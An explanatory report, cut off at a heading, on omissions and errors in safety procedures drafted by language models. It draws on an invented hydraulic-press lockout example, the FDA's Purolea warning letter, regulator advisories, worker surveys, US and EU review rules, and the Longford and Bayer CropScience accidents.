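# Errors in Procedures Written by Language Models and Followed by People

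## What changes when a language model writes a procedure that other people follow?

A procedure is a written sequence of actions for reaching a stated goal. Factories, hospitals, airlines and laboratories use procedures so that a task comes out the same way whoever does it, and nobody has to rely on memory for the dangerous parts. Until recently, the author was usually someone who knew the task or could easily ask someone who did. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of the first drafts. A person reviews and signs the draft, and other people who had no part in writing it carry it out.

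The change of author matters most for what a document leaves out. Readers can see a false statement and doubt it, but they can notice a missing step only if they already know it belongs there.

### The documents and the system around them

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is an approved procedure that an organisation requires its staff to follow for a recurring task. A work instruction usually covers a narrower piece of work in more detail, such as how to change the filter on one particular pump, with torque values and photographs. A checklist is a shorter list of items to do or confirm, mostly written for readers who already know how to do them. Usage varies between industries and the categories overlap, but "procedure" covers all three.

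Document control is the system by which an organisation drafts, approves, issues, revises and withdraws its procedures. The cycle typically starts when a new machine arrives or an incident exposes a fault in an old document. Someone writes a draft, colleagues comment on it, and in careful organisations somebody does a walkdown, going through the procedure step by step at the equipment. The approver then reviews the draft, signs it into force, and gives it a number and an effective date. Staff train on the new version, the organisation withdraws old copies, and the new version stays in use until someone asks for a revision.

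The law requires parts of this cycle for some hazardous work. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's standard *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (29 CFR 1910.147) applies to servicing machines that could start up unexpectedly or release stored energy. Lockout means fixing a lock to a switch, valve or similar device so that nobody can operate it while someone is working on the machine. With one narrow exception, employers must write down their lockout procedures, with specific steps for shutting down, isolating, blocking and securing the machine and for testing that the controls have worked. They must train people, retrain them when a procedure changes, and have the procedure inspected at least once a year by someone other than the workers who use it. A fault in a new procedure could therefore remain for most of a year before this rule requires an inspection.

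Approval turns a draft procedure into an instruction from the employer, which trainers teach and supervisors use to check work. A reader who spots something odd in a draft can say so, but after approval, a worker who departs from the procedure may have to explain why. OSHA requires lockout procedures to include the means of enforcing compliance. Workers have good reason to accept this authority, since improvising around a lockout procedure is also dangerous. But they are relying on the approver to know the machine or to have had the procedure checked by someone who does.

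### How a language model drafts a procedure

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, including manuals, safety guides and how-to pages, then train it further to respond to requests. When asked for a lockout procedure for a press, it produces the words that plausibly come next, so the result tends to have the content and layout that such documents usually have. That content is often good, but the training text seldom includes facts about a particular machine in a particular building. Unless somebody supplies them, the model has no information about how the press is piped, what a contractor changed on it, which label is on which valve, or how much the people who will use the procedure already know. Current systems can search the web and read attached files, which narrows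 the gap, though a manufacturer's manual describes the machine as it left the factory, before any later changes. A model can also ask questions before drafting, but the answers are limited by what the person requesting the procedure knows.

The model also has no chance to test the procedure. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a project that tests how well models write how-to procedures, separates executable procedures, which can be checked by running them, from descriptive ones, which a model can only put into words. Software is largely executable, so a model that writes code can run it and fix what breaks. Machine maintenance is descriptive. Unless someone arranges a trial, a descriptive procedure is first tested when a worker follows it.

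### An invented example: the hydraulic press

Suppose a metalworking shop owns a hydraulic press, in which an electric pump pushes oil into a cylinder to drive a ram down onto the workpiece. A contractor later added an accumulator, a vessel in which compressed gas keeps a reserve of oil under pressure so that the press can cycle faster. The accumulator can stay pressurized after the pump stops. A safety coordinator who has never serviced the press asks a language model for a lockout procedure for replacing a leaking hydraulic hose. The request describes the press, its electric motor and its main disconnect switch but does not mention the accumulator.

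OSHA lists six elements for applying energy control, in a fixed order. The table sets them beside the model's draft.

| Element | What OSHA requires | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Before shutdown, the authorised employee knows the type and size of the energy, its hazards and the means of controlling it | "Energy source: electrical"; notice to nearby staff |
| Shutdown | An orderly stop, using the machine's established procedure | Stop the press at the control panel |
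| Isolation | Locate and operate every isolating device needed to cut the machine off from its energy | Open the main electrical disconnect |
| Lockout or tagout | Authorised employees fix a lock or tag to each isolating device | Lock and tag the disconnect |
| Stored energy | Relieve, disconnect, restrain or otherwise make safe all hazardous stored energy; keep verifying if it could build up again | Nothing |
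| Verification | Confirm isolation and de-energisation before starting work | Press the start button; if the press does not start, begin work |

Two actions are missing from the fifth row. Somebody has to bleed the accumulator, by opening a valve so that the pressurised oil drains back to the tank, and then check that the gauge reads zero. Otherwise, oil can jet from the hose fitting as the worker loosens it. Somebody also has to block the ram with a prop strong enough to hold it, because the ram may fall when the oil holding it up escapes.

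The draft still reads as complete. It has a purpose statement, a list of protective equipment, numbered steps in the correct order, a verification step and a closing part on clearing tools away and restoring power. The step numbers have no gap, because the model numbered only the steps it wrote. When the worker presses the start button in the verification step, nothing happens, because the disconnect has cut power to the pump. This result is reassuring, but the test doesn't check the oil pressure. OSHA defines "energized" to include a machine that contains residual or stored energy, so by that definition the press is still energised when the worker picks up a spanner.

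The rule requiring written procedures exempts machines that meet eight conditions, including a single, easily identified energy source and no stored energy that could endanger anyone. The press described in the coordinator's request looks a lot like such a machine, but the actual press on the shop floor fails the first condition.

A good model might well add "release all stored energy" without prompting, since the line is standard in lockout guidance. That instruction would help, because it could make the coordinator stop and ask what energy that is. But it would still not specify any valve, gauge or prop, and OSHA asks for specific steps. Chang and colleagues treat severe vagueness as a failure in itself. One of their cases is a recipe for glazed nuts that leaves out the cooking times and whether the lid should be on or off.

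### Names for the errors

An omission is a needed step, value, warning or condition that the document leaves out, such as the instruction to bleed the accumulator. A commission error is something wrong that the document states, such as a false value or a step in the wrong place. In the press draft, the omission also produced a commission error. The draft says "If the press does not start, begin work," which would be sound advice for a machine with no stored energy but is wrong for this one.

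Both defects can become latent errors, which lie unnoticed in a system until circumstances make them matter. Fitters might use the press procedure for months without harm if they work on Monday mornings, when the accumulator has leaked down over the weekend and the ram is resting at the bottom of its stroke. Each uneventful job makes the document look more trustworthy. Such a defect is also a shared error because it affects every use of the document, whereas a fitter's slip affects only one job.

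Deciding which defects are serious enough to count is partly a matter of judgement. Chang and colleagues use the term "critical failure" for an omission, contradiction or other defect bad enough to prevent the goal or make the procedure unusable as instructions. In one of their examples, the goal is to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment. The model's steps ran from engaging a notary to collecting the final receipt, but left out the 30 days the co-owners have to say whether they want to buy. Counting the steps would not have exposed the omission, because the model wrote five and the target was five.

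Their definition depends on whether the reader can reach the goal, which is not quite enough for industrial work. A fitter who followed the press draft could, with luck, still replace the hose successfully. "Dangerous gap" is the better term when a gap could injure someone, whether or not the job gets done.

### Work as written and work as done

Work as written is the task as the document describes it, while work as done is what people actually do, including unrecorded habits, shortcuts, and private corrections to errors in the document. In the invented shop, an experienced worker may always bleed the accumulator even though the procedure omits the step. The omission then does no harm until a contractor or new starter takes the job. An author who talks to the experienced worker can learn about the habit, but a model working from a typed request and published text has this information only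 if somebody has written it down.

Human authors leave a great deal unwritten too. *Comparative Analysis of Standard Operating Procedures Across Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) puts numbers on this for 29 procedures with 517 steps, drawn from airliner manuals, a proposed airlock cabin for astronauts and the owner's manual of a Tesla Model 3. Analysts divided each step into elements, such as what triggers it, where to look for the trigger, what to do and which control to use. They then worked out what share of those elements the operator had to supply from knowledge of the system:

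recall score = 100 × (elements left to the operator's system knowledge) ÷ (all elements in the step)

A simple action step has four elements, so a step that leaves two of them to the operator scores 50%. The average was 46% for the airline procedures, 44% for the car and 71% for the airlock, though the airlock procedures were hypothetical ones modelled on International Space Station practice. The scores depend on the analysts' view of what a step needs, but they show that procedures normally leave things out, often harmlessly when the reader has the right training. Leaving out a line that an airline captain doesn't need can endanger a temporary worker, so whoever asks a model for a draft has to tell it about the readers as well as the machine.

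### How many people use models this way

There are no good counts of how many procedures in force began as a model's draft, only figures for related things. Chang and colleagues report that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations seek how-to advice, citing *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). More than a billion people now use the service, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so that share would amount to a very large number of procedures. But Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages had grown to more than 70% of all use by mid-2025, so most of these procedures probably never reach a workplace.

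*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that writing is the largest topic in work-related conversations, at about 40% of them in OpenAI's worldwide data, but that category includes emails and much else. The data also exclude company accounts, so they probably understate business use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026).

Surveys of safety staff are more relevant, but their results differ. Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council's *The Safety Shift* (2026) surveyed 1,053 US managers and professionals in safety and related roles. Twenty per cent reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% moderate or limited use, and 2% none. In Britain, a 2026 survey by the training provider Astutis, covered in FMJ's *Safety professionals warn of AI over-reliance risk as adoption accelerates*, found that one in ten health and safety professionals actively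 used AI. The gap may partly reflect the questions, since the American respondents, mostly senior, described their organisations' programmes, while the British ones described their own use. Neither result separates drafting procedures from other uses of AI. The only figure that does is weak. Johnson (2025), in *ASSP Safety*, reports an AI vendor executive's estimate that 50–60% of professionals use ChatGPT to write documents such as confined space entry protocols.

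The best evidence that drafting is a leading use of AI comes from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 examples of AI in industry from the regulator's own staff and from an anonymous survey in late 2024. Generating health and safety documents was the largest specific category, at 25.1%, but it includes risk assessments and policies as well as procedures. An automatic classifier sorted the examples, and survey respondents volunteered through LinkedIn and similar channels, so the figure doesn't show what share of industry uses AI this way. One respondent's firm already used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to write safety documents. It limited the model to low-risk tasks, had management review the output, and planned to extend AI to inspections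 and permits within three years.

*Making Safety Communication Understandable* (Brundage, 2026) shows the appeal. Brundage is a safety specialist at a Cargill meat plant in South Carolina, where two people look after safety for 350 employees. With AI, writing a policy takes about one day instead of three. Brundage also had AI compare 50 nearly identical job task procedures and merge them, so workers now follow one document for work that 50 used to cover. For a plain-language radiation safety policy, Brundage checked the AI's draft against the state's legislation, which is a sound check for a policy whose content comes from the law. The coordinator in the press example could check the draft against OSHA's standard and find that the draft omits stored energy, but would have to go to the press to find the accumulator.

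## What has gone wrong so far, and who is held responsible?

The safety specialist at the Cargill plant checked an AI draft against the law before using it, but Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, had AI write its manufacturing documents and did not check them. This is probably the best-documented case so far of a firm getting into trouble over model-written procedures. A Canadian safety regulator and a survey of American workers provide further, much less detailed evidence.

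### The Purolea letter

The main record of the case is *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. FDA sent it on 2 April 2026 after inspecting the plant over three days in October 2025. The firm told investigators that it used "AI agents" to help it comply with FDA's rules. The term usually means AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. FDA blacked out what is probably the product's name. The agents had written drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. A master record is the template that a drug maker copies for every batch, so any error in it is copied too.

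A firm that uses AI to help write such documents must make sure they are accurate and comply with current good manufacturing practice, the US rules for making drugs. Purolea had not reviewed its documents for this, and FDA counted the missing review as a separate violation.

FDA also objected to how much the firm relied on AI to know what the law required. Purolea had shipped drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specifications. When investigators pointed this out, the firm said it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

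Proofreading would not have exposed that omission, because procedures can read well even when nobody has done the validation study they should be based on. Someone trained in drug manufacturing would have asked to see the study. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, who thought nobody at the firm knew enough to recognise the AI's errors. Purolea may not be unusual. In a study from Enhensa, covered in EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026), 40% of compliance teams acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. That figure covers regulatory guidance, not procedures, but bad guidance can affect which procedures a firm thinks it needs.

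The investigator also found insects, filth, leaves and clutter at the plant, and a loading-dock door that opened the production area directly to the outdoors. Purolea released finished products without testing them for microbes. It relied on suppliers' certificates for its ingredients without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable, and it did too little to identify ingredients at risk of a contaminant that has killed people elsewhere. Its quality unit, the group responsible for approving or rejecting the plant's products, failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two of its products, labelled for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs.

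FDA blames none of this on AI. The AI-written specifications may have left out some of the missing tests, but a firm this badly run might have written poor procedures without AI.

FDA doesn't link any injury to the AI-written documents either, and it doesn't quote any errors from them. Richardson described the output as "completely inaccurate", but FDA's stated complaint is that nobody had checked it. The letter is therefore good evidence that a manufacturer relied on AI documents without reviewing them, but it offers little evidence of how many errors they contained.

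Purolea committed to stop making and distributing drugs at the plant. FDA doesn't give the firm's reasons, so there is little basis for saying that the use of AI caused the shutdown. ECA's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, a short commentary from a European manufacturing-practice association, concludes that the closure left the deficiencies without further consequences. That seems too optimistic, because unexpired products were still in US distribution, and FDA asked how the firm would verify that they met their specifications. It also asked the firm to commit to acting quickly, with recalls if necessary, if complaints or test results revealed a problem.

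If Purolea starts up again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything the AI produces. FDA did not tell the firm to stop using AI. Richardson drew the same conclusion and, on a subject FDA did not address, added that manufacturers should ideally use a closed system so that they know which source material the AI draws on.

In *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*, the law firm Morgan Lewis says the Purolea letter was the FDA's first warning letter about a company's use of AI as a compliance tool. It says earlier letters about AI dealt with whether an AI product was itself a medical device. The firm advises clients that relying on AI is no defence.

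### Faults that a safety regulator has seen

WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, published an advisory in 2026 about problems it had observed in AI-generated safety documents. Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026) gives the list:

- policies that refer to the legislation of other provinces
- documents that cite US safety standards
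- inaccurate or incomplete content
- filings that leave out the hazards of the particular workplace, or procedures that the rules require
- privacy and confidentiality problems

The wrong-country and wrong-province errors presumably occur because a model's training text contains far more about American and Ontarian rules than about those of New Brunswick, which has fewer than a million people. A reviewer can catch these errors fairly easily by looking up each citation. A missing hazard is harder to catch because the draft contains nothing to look up. WorkSafeNB told employers to verify the whole document before using it, but its specific instructions were about citations, which should be accurate, current and specific to the province. For hazards, it relied on the employer's own knowledge of the workplace, which it said AI cannot replace.

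WorkSafeNB gave no counts, so its list is evidence that these faults occur, but not of how often. It is also unclear how the regulator could tell which documents AI had written. A New Brunswick policy full of American standards strongly suggests AI wrote it, but someone copying a template from the internet could produce the same thing.

CCOHS (2023), Canada's national occupational health and safety centre, had already warned about employers using ChatGPT to draft guidelines for workers. Its example was an invented employer.

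### What workers report

The only figures on harm come from Tradesafe, which sells lockout devices and other safety equipment and would benefit if employers worried more about bad lockout procedures. It surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades in September 2026. Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026) gives the study's publication date as 6 October.

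*Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the survey results. Of the 399 respondents who could see how their workplace produces safety documents, 51% said it uses generative AI to help write them. Some 36% of workers reported seeing AI-written safety documents with faults such as outdated requirements, vague wording or a missing hazard step. *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (EHS Today, 2026) also lists incorrect information among the faults. Because the question groups all these faults together, a reference to last year's edition of a standard counts the same as a lockout procedure with no step for stored energy, and the 36% figure does not show how many people had seen a dangerous gap.

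One in five respondents reported seeing an adverse outcome linked to such an error:

| Reported outcome | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Near miss | 11% |
| Minor injury | 7% |
| Failed inspection | 6% |
| Damage to equipment or property | 5% |
| Serious injury | 3% |

The rows add up to more than 20%, so some people must have reported more than one outcome. If the percentages refer to the full sample, about 15 people said they had seen a serious injury. These are respondents' own reports, so they depend on workers knowing that AI wrote the document, that it was wrong, and that the error contributed to what happened. Few people on a shop floor are in a position to know all three.

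The share of respondents who reported a bad outcome also looks rather high next to the share who had seen a faulty document. If everyone who reported an outcome had also seen a faulty document, more than half of the people who had seen one had also seen it lead to something bad. But an omission can do no harm for months, as with the accumulator that leaks down over the weekend, so most faulty documents probably caused nothing that anyone noticed. Some respondents may have overreported bad outcomes, or remembered the faulty documents because something went wrong. The survey is a reason to look for injuries, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

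Tradesafe's figures on review are easier to interpret because people were describing their own workplace's routine, but the answers still varied widely by role. 74% of company leaders said AI-drafted documents were independently reviewed before use, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Frontline workers may simply not see the review, since only 31% of them had any view of how safety documents are produced. That doesn't explain the low figure for safety professionals, who would often be the people doing the review. Herbert Post, Tradesafe's vice president, suggested that leaders may believe a qualified check takes place that workers do not see. Leaders and safety staff may also mean different things by "independent review". A manager might count a quick read by a colleague, while a safety professional might count only a check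 by someone who knows the machine. Tilo doesn't report how many safety professionals took part, and there may not have been many in a sample of 514 people across four roles.

EHS Today inverted the same result, reporting that 77% of safety professionals do not report independent review. The arithmetic is right, but the 77% may include people who didn't know whether there was a review, as well as those who said there was none. Tilo reports that 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. EHS Today reported that 82% said there was no such policy, but some of them may not have known either.

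Tradesafe also ran a small experiment on blame. It showed respondents a safety procedure containing a mistake and randomly varied whether a person had written it, AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it. Asked who was to blame if someone was seriously injured because of the unreviewed draft, 56% chose the company's leaders or its safety department, and 9% chose the employee who had handled the document. The share blaming leadership or the safety department was 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed AI draft. With roughly 170 people in each group, the gap between 56% and 39% is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the gap between 56% and 49% could easily be. So respondents seem to have cared whether someone reviewed the AI draft, but it's not clear that they cared whether a person or a machine wrote the procedure.

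FDA's letter and the coverage of WorkSafeNB's advisory and Tradesafe's survey identify no specific injury that an investigator traced to a model-written procedure. This is only weak evidence that no such injuries have occurred. An accident investigator who finds a bad procedure can see from the document control records who approved it and when, but those records may well not show what software produced the first draft. Unless someone asks about the software, the injury would be recorded as an ordinary case of an inadequate procedure.

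### The legal duty to review

Purolea could not blame its software, and employers can't either under ordinary workplace safety law. WorkSafeNB reminded employers that they still have a duty of due diligence when they use AI, which in Canadian law broadly means taking all reasonable care. EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* reaches the same conclusion about American employers under OSHA's rules.

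The four most relevant provisions in the US Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) do not mention AI, but each places its duty on the firm regardless of who or what wrote the draft.

| Provision | Whom it covers | What the firm must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 211.22(c) | Drug makers | Have the quality unit approve or reject procedures and specifications that affect the product | How the unit examines a document before deciding |
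| 21 CFR 211.100 | Drug makers | Have the departments concerned draft, review and approve production procedures, and have the quality unit review and approve them too | Whether anyone tries the procedure out at the equipment |
| 29 CFR 1910.119(f) | Sites with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals | Review operating procedures as often as necessary to keep them in line with current practice, and certify each year that they are current and accurate | How the employer establishes that they are accurate |
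| 29 CFR 1910.147(c)(6) | Employers with lockout procedures | Inspect each procedure at least once a year, correct any deviations or inadequacies, and certify that the inspection took place | Whether anyone checks the procedure before its first use |

The drug rules are the strictest about timing, because a production procedure doesn't count as approved until the quality unit approves it. The text of 211.22(c) only makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures. FDA went further in the Purolea letter and treated that responsibility as a duty to make sure AI-written documents are accurate. On that interpretation, a quality unit that signed every document without reading it would break the rule. FDA also cited 211.100 for the missing process validation, so it expects evidence about the process itself as well as good paperwork.

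OSHA's chemical process rule helps a reviewer more, because it lists what the operating procedures must contain. They must cover each phase of operation, including start-up, normal running and emergency shutdown. They must also state the operating limits, what happens if the process goes outside them, the hazards and precautions, and the safety systems. A reviewer can use that list to spot a draft with no emergency shutdown. But the list is the same for every plant, so it doesn't help anyone notice that the shutdown steps omit a particular valve.

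The yearly lockout inspection, by contrast, is mainly meant to check whether people are following the procedure and the standard. At the hydraulic press, an inspector watches the fitter open the disconnect, lock it, tag it and press the start button, all as the document describes. If the inspector compares the work only with the procedure, the press passes. But the standard also requires the employer to deal with stored energy and correct inadequacies in the procedure, so an inspector who knows about the accumulator should fail the press. An inspector who doesn't know about it has the same information as the approver had.

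The offence is simpler to prove when an employer has no procedure at all. Two powerline technicians in New Brunswick fell nearly 16 metres when a transmission pole failed, and one later died. Their employer, New Brunswick Power, pleaded guilty to failing to prepare a written procedure for taking injured workers to a health-care facility and was fined $75,000 in April 2026, according to OHS Insider's *New Brunswick MIR* (2026). The charge did not concern the fall itself, and the report does not mention AI.

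Language models make it easy to avoid the offence of having no written procedures. New Brunswick's Occupational Health and Safety Act requires employers with 20 or more employees in the province to have a written safety programme that includes written work procedures, according to *OHS in New Brunswick*, a guide from the small-business association CFIB. A firm with no procedures can now produce a full set in an afternoon. Some of those firms will be safer for it. Others will have documents that satisfy an inspector who only asks whether a procedure exists. An inspector will have to read the procedures closely, or visit the machine, to find out whether they are any good.

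Injured people may also bring tort claims, which are civil suits for compensation. Companies generally owe a duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, and Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) warns that failing to identify or address foreseeable risks can expose them to these claims. The law firm was writing about AI tools that detect hazards, but the same reasoning applies to AI-written procedures. After public warnings from FDA and WorkSafeNB, an employer would struggle to argue that errors in such procedures were unforeseeable. In the United States, workers' compensation law blocks most tort claims by a firm's own employees, so suits over a bad procedure would more likely come from a contractor's staff or the public.

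### Europe's unfinished rule

The European Union has come closest to writing a rule for this kind of AI, but the rule is still a draft and would cover only medicines. Annex 22 would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reports that inspectors from EU countries drafted it with an international association of drug inspectorates, and that the European Commission opened a consultation on 7 July 2025. According to ECA's *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, the draft would have companies define each model's purpose, measure its performance, manage its test data, keep monitoring it, and have procedures for human review "where necessary".

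The draft was stricter about generative AI, including language models, and stated that companies should not use it in critical manufacturing applications. Many respondents to the consultation wanted the rules to allow more use of such tools, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is now reassessing the restriction. It scheduled a workshop on the subject for 30 June and 1 July 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

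It is unclear how the restriction would have applied to a model that only drafts procedures. A production instruction can affect the safety of a medicine, which suggests that writing one is a critical use. But a company could argue that the drafting is non-critical because a person is supposed to read and approve the draft before anyone acts on it. The strength of that argument depends on how well the person reviews the draft.

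EMA has finished reviewing the comments on the annex, as GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports from a 2026 conference. Its inspectors planned to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, but there was no date yet for adoption, according to the software vendor Scilife. The annex was still a draft on 17 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). Even a final version would be guidance, and the binding duties come from the EU legislation behind it, as IntuitionLabs (2026), another vendor, points out.

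### What counts as a review

All of these regimes rely on somebody reviewing the procedure, but none spells out what the reviewer has to do. FDA comes nearest. In the Purolea letter, it specified who must do the review (an authorised person in the quality unit) and what the review must achieve (accurate, compliant documents), but left the method to the firm. It did not tell the firm to compare a draft with the equipment or the manufacturer's manual, try the procedure out, or record what the reviewer checked. Nor does FDA suggest how many AI-written pages one person can sensibly approve in a day, which matters more now that a model can write them in minutes.

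Commentators ask for more than the regulations do. OSHA's lockout standard does not require a second person to approve a new procedure. EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy* calls for a competent person to establish whether the document is right, matches the law and applies to the operation. Post, the Tradesafe vice president, wants a named person who knows the task and the site to sign every procedure before it reaches the shop floor. Either requirement would rule out approval by someone who has never seen the machine.

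A practical argument for the vagueness is that a hospital, a refinery and a six-person machine shop need different checks, and a detailed federal method would probably suit none of them. But it also means that the law mostly tests a review by its result, and often only after something has gone wrong. Suppose the metalworking shop's manager reads the press procedure, finds it clear and signs it. If oil then injures a fitter, OSHA can cite the shop because the procedure has no specific steps for stored energy, and the manager's signature is a weak defence. If nobody gets hurt and no inspector visits, the same reading passes for a review. The legal texts assume that reviewers like this manager can find the errors in a draft, which is an assumption that experiments can test.

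Responsibility falls fairly clearly on the firm, and FDA addressed its letter to Purolea's owner by name. Workers in New Brunswick must also work safely and report hazards, according to CFIB, so a fitter who noticed the missing bleed step would have to report it. None of the provisions described here puts any duty on the company that built the model.

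## How do gaps in written procedures lead to accidents?

Few injuries from model-written procedures have been documented, but investigators have studied accidents involving human-written procedures for decades. A gap in a procedure rarely hurts anyone by itself. Usually the equipment must also be in an unusual state, the people present must lack the knowledge that the document leaves out, and any device that should have stopped them must be missing, broken or switched off. Explosions at an Australian gas plant and an American pesticide plant both happened this way, though the written procedure mattered more in the Australian explosion.

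### Longford, 1998

On 25 September 1998, a steel vessel broke open at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria. Two workers died, eight were injured, and Melbourne lost its natural gas supply for about two weeks. A Royal Commission investigated, and the coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* relied heavily on its findings.

Gas Plant 1, the oldest part of the site, used a light oil to absorb ethane and heavier hydrocarbons from natural gas. The oil was called "lean" before it absorbed them and "rich" afterwards. On its way back to the absorbers, the hot lean oil flowed through a series of heat exchangers and warmed the cold rich oil coming the other way. One of these exchangers, GP905, normally ran at about 100°C. If the lean oil stopped while cold liquid kept arriving, GP905 would get cold enough to make its steel brittle.

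Bob Weiss, a technical expert to the Commission, reconstructed the morning in Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018):

- **08:19 to 08:30.** The lean oil pumps shut down automatically, and the operators could not get them going again. Cold liquid kept flowing out of the absorbers.
- **By 09:30.** GP905 had cooled to about −48°C. Ice had formed on nearby equipment, and a neighbouring exchanger was leaking.
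- **About 10:40.** The supervisor decided to shut the plant down. Gas stopped entering by 11:14, but the oil circuit stayed under pressure.
- **About 12:00.** Supervisors decided to restart the lean oil slowly, hoping that the warmth would stop the leak. A pump probably started at around 12:17.
- **12:25.** Hot oil had entered GP905 and heated the steel unevenly, and the vessel cracked. More than 20 tonnes of vaporising liquid escaped, drifted to some gas-fired heaters about 170 metres away, and caught fire.

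The operators had treated the loss of lean oil as a production problem. Esso's current procedures gave them no reason to think otherwise, because they contained no instructions for it. The Red Book, an out-of-date manual that nobody used to run the plant any more, did include an instruction to shut down the absorbers. According to Weiss, isolating the rich oil from the absorbers would have prevented the accident, but Esso removed the requirement to do this when it standardised its procedures.

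The old instruction did not give a reason, which may be why it disappeared. An editor tidying up a manual can't easily tell an unexplained safety instruction from an old habit. Weiss recommends that procedures include the reason for each action.

The missing instruction was one of several failures. The Royal Commission blamed the operators' and supervisors' lack of knowledge on poor training. Esso had moved its engineers to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away, so operators had fewer chances to learn from them. Alarms went off so often that operators came to see them as a nuisance. The night shift also didn't mention at handover that a vessel was abnormally cold and overfull.

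Esso had also put off a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) that would probably have exposed the gap. A HAZOP is a structured review in which a team asks, for each part of a plant, what would happen if the flow stopped, the temperature fell, and so on. Esso budgeted for a HAZOP of Gas Plant 1 every year from 1995 to 1998 but never did it. A 1994 risk assessment had skipped hazards of this kind because the HAZOP was supposed to cover them. The Commission thought it "inconceivable" that a HAZOP would have missed the factors behind the accident. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) traces Longford's poor procedures partly to poor hazard identification. The people running the plant no longer knew about the hazard that the procedure needed to cover, so better writing would not have helped much.

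### Institute, West Virginia, 2008

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. The fullest account is *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but does not issue fines.

The plant made an insecticide called methomyl and had to destroy the methomyl left in its waste solvent. It did this in a vessel called the residue treater, where methomyl breaks down in hot solvent and gives off heat. This is safe if the vessel already holds plenty of solvent at about 135°C, because the methomyl breaks down soon after it arrives and the solvent absorbs the heat. In a cool vessel, the methomyl accumulates, and once it starts to react, the heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat.

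Bayer was restarting the unit after replacing both the residue treater and the computer system that controlled the process. The operators struggled to get the solvent ratios right, so methomyl that should have formed crystals stayed dissolved. They saw no crystals and concluded that the unit wasn't making any methomyl. The liquid going to the treater contained as much as 40% methomyl, instead of the normal level of about 22%. Laboratory samples from further upstream had already shown the problem, but the startup team had not reviewed the results.

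At about 4 a.m., an operator began feeding this liquid into the treater before anyone had filled it with clean solvent or heated it. An interlock, a control that keeps a valve shut until conditions are safe, should have prevented this, but the operators had bypassed it, and programmers had left a second interlock bypassed. The treater filled slowly through the day, and by the evening its contents were heating themselves. A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The control room operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to look, and the treater exploded as they approached.

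Bayer's procedure did not require anyone to test the liquid entering the treater, although the company's own hazard analysis had recommended regular samples. The equipment had no place to take one. The procedure also still described the old control system, and the new one displayed some quantities in different units. One operator told investigators that when they first started the process they were "pretty much guessing" at the solvent amounts. The operators were using an unapproved draft, but CSB found the same deficiencies in the approved version that preceded it.

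However, the procedure was right on the most important point. It required operators to fill and heat the treater first, and it included a warning that letting methomyl accumulate could cause a runaway reaction. It also required samples from inside the treater, which nobody took. The CSB attributes the explosion mainly to staff departing from the written startup procedure. Following it might well have saved both workers, so this case is weaker evidence than Longford that a missing instruction can cause harm.

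The 2008 Bayer CropScience explosion is evidence that people stop using a bad document. Only about 400 of the procedure's more than 1,000 pages covered running the unit. Many operators said they didn't rely on it, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) thought its complexity may have put them off. In *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), the board's investigations manager said that bypassing the interlock was also an old habit that managers knew about. Even if the procedure had included the missing sampling step, the operators might also have skipped it.

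### Six kinds of defect

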